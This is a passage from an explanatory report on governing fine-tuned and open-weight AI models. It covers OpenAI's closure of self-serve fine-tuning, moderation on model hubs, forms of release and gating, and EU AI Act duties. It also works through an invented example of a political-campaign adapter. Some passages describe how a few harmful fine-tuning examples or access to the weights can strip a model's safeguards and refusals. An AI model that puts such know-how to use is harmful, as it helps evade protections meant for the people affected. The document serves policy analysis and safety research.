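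On 7 May 2026 OpenAI told customers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and its *Deprecations* page lists three steps. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access the same day. Those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027.

Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which for most will be soon. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes one of these four models on the last permitted day will have it for about eight days, unless OpenAI's sales team agrees to provide dedicated capacity afterwards.

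OpenAI says it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because few customers still need it. In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The email, as quoted, does not mention safety. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, said that the average AI engineer no longer wants to fine-tune models, but that a few specialised firms train more than ever.

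Other companies still offer fine-tuning, and Microsoft, unlike OpenAI, has extended its service. In February 2026, it extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). In April, it made training of o4-mini, a reasoning model, available from more than 13 regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). Sawers reports that businesses can also tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI's change does not affect people who tune open-weight models.

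The closure could make hidden harm rarer or more common. A company that switches from fine-tuning to a well-written prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't accidentally weaken the model's refusals. But a company that still needs a tuned model may train an open-weight one on its own machines, where no outside company tests the result. OpenAI's checks have many gaps, but they catch some models that have started to comply with harmful requests. Nobody has reported how many customers are doing each.

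Much of the evidence that narrow training can change a large commercial model's behaviour comes from experiments on OpenAI's service. After January, researchers outside OpenAI will no longer be able to repeat those experiments there, though current Microsoft customers may still be able to repeat some of them with GPT-4o.

### How hubs moderate models

A hub has a harder job than a fine-tuning service because it didn't train the model and usually doesn't run it. According to Gorwa and Veale, when GPT-4chan appeared in June 2022, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered it and, unlike the large social networks, no department to handle such cases. Staff worked out their response publicly on the model's discussion page.

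In their 2023 study of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, Gorwa and Veale point out that a model is content as well as a tool. Generative models tend to memorise some of their training material and can reproduce it, so a hub may be hosting private or copyrighted text in a file that nobody can read.

The study identifies four practices that hubs had developed by then:

- **Licences.** The uploader attaches terms that forbid certain uses, and the hub can treat a breach as grounds for removal.
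- **Restrictions on access and use.** Hugging Face's gating is the best-known example.
- **Automated moderation.** Software can scan the text and pictures that accompany a model.
- **Open policy development.** The hub discusses its rules with users before and after adopting them.

Licences, gates and consultations do not test how a model behaves, and scanning a listing shows only what the uploader chose to put there. Gorwa and Veale consider many of the safety features that developers build into models quite flawed, and they call moderation through licences creative but possibly unsustainable. The licence breaches that Lin and colleagues found among web services running uncensored models support this doubt, since a licence restrains only people who care about it or expect to be sued.

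A hub has much more control over models it runs itself. Algorithmia, an early marketplace founded in 2013, charged customers for each query to a model on its servers, so it could see unusual use and stop it. A hub cannot do this with a downloaded copy. This suggests that hubs should apply stricter standards to models they offer to run than to files they only store.

### Rules on likenesses and uncensored models

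For years Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people but allowed adapters that reproduced their faces. Hawkins and colleagues found "Celebrity" models still available on the site with the tags "nude" and "nsfw". These models don't prove that anyone broke the rule, but a moderator could have found them in a few minutes by searching for those two words.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, under pressure from its card payment processors. Civitai no longer has to guess what an adapter's maker intended, but the ban also excludes adapters that people made of themselves or with an actor's permission. Asking for evidence of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues proposed, would have kept those adapters, but someone would have had to check the evidence for thousands of uploads.

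Payment companies succeeded where years of criticism had not, because a hub that sells subscriptions can't easily operate without them. But as regulators, they aren't accountable to anyone for the rules they impose, may object to lawful adult content as much as to abuse, and have no power over a site that takes no money.

Judging by what it hosts, Hugging Face is permissive about chatbots that don't refuse requests. Researchers found thousands of them there, many by searching for words like "uncensored". Hugging Face could run the same search, so it has chosen to allow these models, or at least has not made removing them a priority. That choice is defensible, since the models have legitimate uses.

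### Removed models and their copies

Removing a model from a hub rarely removes it from circulation, as the GPT-4chan case showed. People routinely copy models. 10a Labs found more than two compressed copies for each original uncensored model, so a hub that deletes only the original achieves little.

A hub can easily find exact copies of a model by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But compressing a model or merging it with another changes every checksum. The hub then has to rely on the listing again, and an uploader can rename the model, as the role-play service Muah.AI did. Comparing the weights would catch some disguised copies, but the hub would have to load each file.

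Removal can still be worthwhile. Most people who want an adapter of an actress will look on a popular site, and many won't hunt for a torrent if they don't find one there. The case for removal is strongest for models that casual users misuse, such as likeness adapters, and weakest for those that are harmful only when a few determined people use them, since those people will find a copy.

### Whether hubs should test models

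Hubs could test models before publishing them, as fine-tuning services do. Hugging Face had more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and Lin and colleagues estimated that installing each one takes at least ten minutes. At ten minutes each, installing all of them once would take one machine over 13 years, or 100 machines about seven weeks.

The computing needed to test a hub's whole catalogue would probably cost less than the time of the people who handle the results. Suppose that installing and testing an average model takes an hour on a rented machine at $2 an hour. Testing the whole 2024 catalogue would then cost about $1.4 million, and much less if the hub skipped models that hardly anyone downloads. Very large models would cost far more than the average. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models, the hub would have about 7,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, reviewing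 them would take one person about two years of full-time work.

Testing would also bring only a modest benefit. In Egler and colleagues' experiments, an agent that could run only a standard benchmark caught about a fifth of the deliberately harmful models at that false positive rate. Testing would reveal little new about uncensored chatbots, and it would not show whether the person depicted by a likeness adapter had consented.

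Blocking every model that failed would also hurt research. Safety researchers make misbehaving models, such as those in *AuditBench*, on purpose so that others can study them. A small university group whose model wrongly fails has less time to spend on an appeal than a company. If the process became slow enough, people would publish on sites with no rules and no searchable listings.

Hubs could make better use of testing by informing people who download models. A hub could test the most popular fine-tuned models and their starting models, then show both harmful-response rates on the listing, with margins of error. A school looking for a study aid would then see that one candidate answers 15% of harmful requests and its starting model 1%. Nobody would have to prove that the maker meant harm, and researchers could keep publishing faulty models as long as the listing was accurate. The hub could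 gate or remove only models whose purpose or lack of consent makes them unacceptable whatever their scores.

The main obstacle is that hubs have little reason to pay for testing. A fine-tuning service runs its customers' models and has its own name on the product, whereas a hub can say the uploader is responsible. Gorwa and Veale found in 2023 that hubs were regulating themselves, without clear guidance from law or policy. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on, announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. With such a large owner, Hugging Face would find it harder to argue that it can't afford to test popular models. But Nvidia earns more when people run more models, so the purchase alone gives it no particular reason to publish fewer.

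## Deciding whether and how to release

After testing a model, the developer still has to decide how much harm is acceptable and whether and how to release the model. These choices depend on each other, because a model that is too risky to offer for download may be acceptable on a server that its owner can switch off.

Suppose five people at a non-profit organisation have trained an adapter for an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, using 12,000 campaign speeches and canvassing scripts from parties across the political spectrum. The team wants to help local candidates who can't afford a speechwriter, and the model writes leaflets and talks to voters like a canvasser. A content filter flags nothing in the data. But someone could use the model for a covert campaign in which bots talk to voters under false names. The team and its results and estimates below are invented.

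### Forms of release

The table runs from the form of release that is easiest to reverse to the one that is hardest.

| Form of release | What the developer can still do afterwards | What it costs other people |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | Everything | Users get nothing, and outsiders can't check the developer's claims |
| Access for chosen testers | End the access, if the testers never had the weights | Only people the developer picks can study the model |
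| Hosted interface | Filter requests, watch for misuse, cut off users, restore an older version | Users send their text to someone else's server, and researchers can't examine the weights |
| Gated download | Turn away new applicants | Applicants wait and hand over personal details, and the developer can refuse its critics |
| Open download | Publish a corrected version and hope that people switch | Very little, since anyone can run and study the model in private |

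A developer gives up the most control when it moves from a hosted interface to a gated download. If the campaign team ran the model on its own server, it could block any request to impersonate a named voter. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can easily disable such filters, because the filters are programs separate from the model.

A hosted interface loses much of its advantage if customers can fine-tune the model through it. Stanford HAI's policy brief reports that overriding many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's service took ten harmful examples and cost less than $0.20. It concludes that closed models that allow fine-tuning are much closer in risk to open ones than regulators tend to assume.

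Developers can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend this because each stage gives the developer a chance to notice unexpected uses before the last one. One stage can be a fine-tuning service, where the developer would usually leave the training data unrestricted to see what people attempt. But small stages can miss rare misuse. If 0.4% of users would misuse the campaign model, a trial with 300 users has about a 30% chance of including none of them.

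Some researchers are working on ways to release a model that fall between hosting it and offering it for download. In a split deployment, users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps a few layers on its own server. This makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another idea is to encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has processed, but Casper and colleagues report that current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and the campaign team's model is more than a hundred times larger than that.

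### Whether gating works

There is little evidence that gating reduces misuse, and the best-known cases are failures. Hugging Face gated GPT-4chan and then blocked it, but copies were already circulating. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them as a torrent.

These cases show that gated models leak, but not how many people a gate turned away before the leak. Measuring that would take two similar models, one gated and one open, and a way to count the misuse of each. Developers rarely release such pairs, and people who misuse a model don't report it.

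Like removal from a hub, a gate probably works best against casual misuse, because some people will give up if they have to provide a name and a reason. But a consultancy planning a covert campaign could apply to the campaign team for access and truthfully say that it does ordinary consulting work.

The risk of a leak grows with every person the developer approves. If each approved user has a 0.1% chance of passing the file on, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

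1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is about 18% for 200 users and about 26% for 300. The 0.1% is a guess, but the formula shows why a gate that admits almost everyone adds little protection.

### Limits set before the tests

The campaign team writes down its tests and limits before running anything. For three of the four limits, it commits to judging by the unfavourable end of the 95% interval, to keep a bad model from passing a small or noisy test by luck.

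| Test | Limit | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 harmful requests, 100 of them about campaigning | Harmful-response rate below 5% | 2.8%, interval 1.4% to 4.9% |
| 3,000 factual claims, each from a different simulated conversation | Accuracy at most 5 points below the starting model's | 2 points below, interval 0 to 4 |
| 1,000 answers to 100 open questions, laid out like the training scripts | No malicious answers | None |
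| Trial with 2,400 people | At most 1,500 extra voters changed by covert campaigns | 1.0 point more people changed sides, interval −1.0 to 3.0 |

The first version of the model failed the first test with a rate of 7.5%. The team added examples of refusals to the training data, lowered the learning rate, retrained the model, and tested this second version on new prompts. The table shows the results.

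In the trial, 1,200 participants talked with the tuned model and another 1,200 with the starting model. The team had removed the refusals from both models and given both the same instruction to persuade, since a covert operator would do the same. In the tuned model's group, 84 people changed sides on the issue, compared with 72 in the starting model's group. Paying the participants costs about £10,000 at the rates described earlier.

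The trial shows why the team has to set the limit first. A difference of 1.0 point is not statistically significant here, so a team that had spent a year on the model could truthfully report "no significant difference" and put the weights online. But the trial can't rule out a difference of 3.0 points, and the team had already agreed to judge by that figure.

A written limit works only if the team can't quietly change it. The team can give a dated copy to someone outside, name the person who can stop the release, and agree to report every version that failed. It may still revise the limit for a good reason, but it should publish that reason and test again with new prompts. OpenAI did not disclose its threshold for gpt-oss, so outsiders could not check whether it had changed.

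Choosing the number still takes judgement. The team picked 1,500 voters because that is roughly the winning margin in a close parliamentary seat, but somebody else might argue for 500 or 5,000. Limits also cover only problems the team thought of, so any tester should be able to delay the release over a problem that isn't on the list.

### The decision and what would reverse it

The team estimates the marginal risk with the formula given earlier, R = N × m × (s₁ − s₀) × H. Here s₁ and s₀ are the chances that one conversation makes a voter switch sides, so H is the number of conversations each covert operator holds. The form of release affects N, m and H, but not the trial result, s₁ − s₀.

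| Form of release | N | m | H | Extra voters, best estimate | Extra voters, upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | 5,000 | 0.4% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Gated download, with an 18% chance of a leak | 200 | 0.2% | 10,000 | about 400 | about 1,190 |
| Hosted interface | 200 | 0.2% | 500 | 2 | 6 |

If 0.4% of the open download's 5,000 users are covert operators, there are 20 of them. Each holds 10,000 conversations, and at the upper end 3% of those change a voter who would not have changed otherwise, for a total of 6,000 voters. The gated figure assumes that a leaked model reaches as many people as an open one. For the hosted version, the team expects to notice and cut off an operator after about 500 conversations.

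The limit of 1,500 allows a gated download but not an open one. I would still start with a hosted version, because the estimate for the gated download depends on a guessed leak rate and a leak can't be undone.

Several changes in the numbers would reverse the decision:

- **More approved users.** With 300 instead of 200, the upper estimate for the gated download rises to about 1,690 and breaks the limit. The most the team could approve is about 260.
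- **A smaller advantage in persuasion.** An open download would pass if the upper end of the interval fell from 3.0 points to 0.75. Even if the two models did equally well in the trial, this would take about 7,700 people per group and more than £60,000.
- **Fewer misusers.** The open download would also pass if 0.1% of users were covert operators instead of 0.4%. Nobody can measure this share well enough to tell the two apart, so the team shouldn't let it decide the matter.
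- **A better alternative.** If covert operators could use a commercial chatbot that changes 8% of voters, the tuned model would give them no advantage. The team would have to show that the chatbot's owner wouldn't detect and ban them.

The calculation covers only changes of opinion caused by deliberate deception. These changes fade within months, so they matter most just before a vote. The first three tests deal with harm to honest users, and a low marginal risk doesn't excuse failing them. A team that can't afford a trial has no good estimate of s₁ − s₀, so it should choose a form of release it can reverse.

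### What to tell people who use the model

A model card is a document, published with a model, that describes the model's purpose, how its developer made it and how it performed in tests. Readers need enough detail to repeat the main tests and to judge whether those tests fit their own use. The campaign team's card might contain the following.

| Subject | What the card states |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The exact version and its checksum |
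| Training data | Sources and dates of the speeches and scripts, the share from each party, and what the team removed |
| Authors of the data | People wrote the speeches; a named language model rewrote 3,000 of the scripts, using the system prompt shown |
| Training | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes, seed and system prompt |
| Safety results | Both models' harmful-response rates with intervals, and the first version's failure |
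| Known faults | About 2 points fewer of its factual claims are correct than the starting model's |
| Gaps in testing | English only, and no conversations spread over several days |
| Safeguards | Which ones run on the team's server and do not come with a download |
| Contact | Where to report misuse, and what would make the team withdraw the model |

Who or what wrote the data matters because of subliminal learning, and the system prompt matters because some faults appear only when it is present. If the canvassing scripts contain voters' names, the team can't publish the dataset, but it can publish this record and let vetted researchers see the rest. The team should also withhold the trial transcripts, since someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

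EU law requires providers to tell downloaders less than this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation that a provider must give companies building on its model covers intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and the origin of the training data. Safety test results are not on the list and belong in a separate file that authorities can request. Providers of most open-source models don't have to keep either document.

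A model card also depends on its author's honesty, which a hub can't easily check.

### EU duties for people who modify a model

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original (European Commission, 2025).

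If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, a class that covers the most capable models.

The campaign team is far below the limit. Suppose its starting model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the team trained it on another 20 million tokens three times. Both runs involve the same number of parameters, so the ratio of compute is roughly the ratio of tokens, 60 million to 15 trillion, or one in 250,000. To reach the limit of a third, the team would have to train on about five trillion tokens. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet this criterion and says it may change its approach.

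The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the test of significant change applies case by case. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads the guidelines as leaving the original provider responsible for smaller modifications, even those made by somebody else, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name or trademark. The campaign team would do that, so on Orrick's reading it might have duties that the Commission's FAQ suggests it doesn't have.

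Those duties would be light. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new data, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation unless they carry systemic risk. A provider can check users' identities before a download and keep the exemption, as long as the checks are reasonable and don't unfairly discriminate, but loses it by using a research-only licence. A provider who gave the model only to approved local campaigns would probably lose it too, because the Commission expects anyone interested to be able to get the model.

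The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) explains that the July amendments did not postpone these providers' duties.

### Abuse imagery and authorised testing

The July amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

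A provider breaks the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification. Using a system is illegal only if the user's aim is to make the material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

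It is less clear how the ban applies to an adapter that reproduces a woman's face. The ban covers AI systems, and the adapter's maker could argue that a small file of weights is not a system. The nudity usually comes from a second adapter that the user adds. Loading that adapter takes a few clicks, so a court might not consider it a significant technical modification, but nobody has decided this. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a schoolboy who makes such an image of a classmate may fall outside this ban, though criminal law may still apply.

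Enforcement has begun unevenly. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable on the first day, according to Politico reporting cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national bodies meant to supervise the Act.

A developer who tests whether a model can produce child abuse images may break the law, because a successful test creates such an image. The EU ban allows this testing only where national law provides a defence. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce these images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In November 2025 the government added a proposal to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection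 organisations to test models for this ability. The scheme depends on regulations, so before testing, a developer needs to confirm that it is in force and covers the planned test.

### Harms that these rules miss

No rule described above requires the campaign team to check whether its training weakened the model's refusals, whether flawed data made the model malicious on other subjects, or whether the model picked up traits through lists of numbers. All of these can result from training on a few thousand examples, which takes far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The ten examples that cost less than $0.20 show that the amount of computing is a poor measure of a change in safety.

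The law covers persuasion only in part. Under the AI Act, a system meant to influence how people vote is high-risk if voters are directly exposed to its output. That would include a canvassing chatbot built on the team's model, but the July amendments delayed the high-risk duties for such systems until December 2027. The Act also bans deliberately manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but that ban would be hard to apply to a companion chatbot that flatters its users as a side effect of being trained to be warm.

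The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The draft advises developers to anticipate misuse, plan for it, measure the risk, manage it before deployment and watch for misuse afterwards. The advice is voluntary and focuses on severe threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A small team could benefit from following the same steps, but guidance on misuse doesn't cover a model that harms people who use it honestly.

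### Who is responsible

People disagree about whether a model's publisher, its host or its user should be held responsible for harm. The argument for holding the user responsible is that only the user decides to deceive a voter or make a fake nude image of a classmate. Most people who download the campaign model would use it to write leaflets. Stanford HAI's brief recommends that policymakers focus on how people use models and stop treating open and closed models as separate categories.

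The user responsible for harm is difficult to find. Casper and colleagues note that an open-weight model often passes through many hands and several countries before it does harm, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable. Victims of a covert campaign may not even know that they talked to a machine.

The publisher is easier to find and knows more. The campaign team chose the data, can cheaply compare the model with its starting point, and is the last party that can prevent an irreversible release. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to design the ban on undressing tools, argues similarly in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that reprimanding platforms had not worked, so he wanted to ban the technology itself. His argument is persuasive for a tool with one abusive purpose, but weaker for a model with many ordinary uses, whose maker can't foresee them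 all. Heavy liability could also drive hobbyists to publish anonymously.

The Commission considers the provider to be whoever develops and uploads a model, not the site that hosts it. Campaigners want oversight to go further, and Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness argues that it should extend to app stores, platforms and payment services. The Commission has begun to do this under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, by asking Google, Apple and Meta what they do about undressing apps. A host can act on thousands of models at once, but it usually can't tell a model's purpose from its file.

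Each party should be held responsible for what it could have known and prevented. If the campaign team never tested its model and the model gives a voter the wrong polling date, the team is at fault. If someone reports that an adapter depicts her without her consent and the hub leaves it up, the hub shares the blame. An operator who runs bots under invented names is responsible for the deception, whatever the model card allowed. By contrast, Orrick reads current EU law as leaving much of the compliance for small modifications to the company that trained the original model, which may not know the modified one exists.
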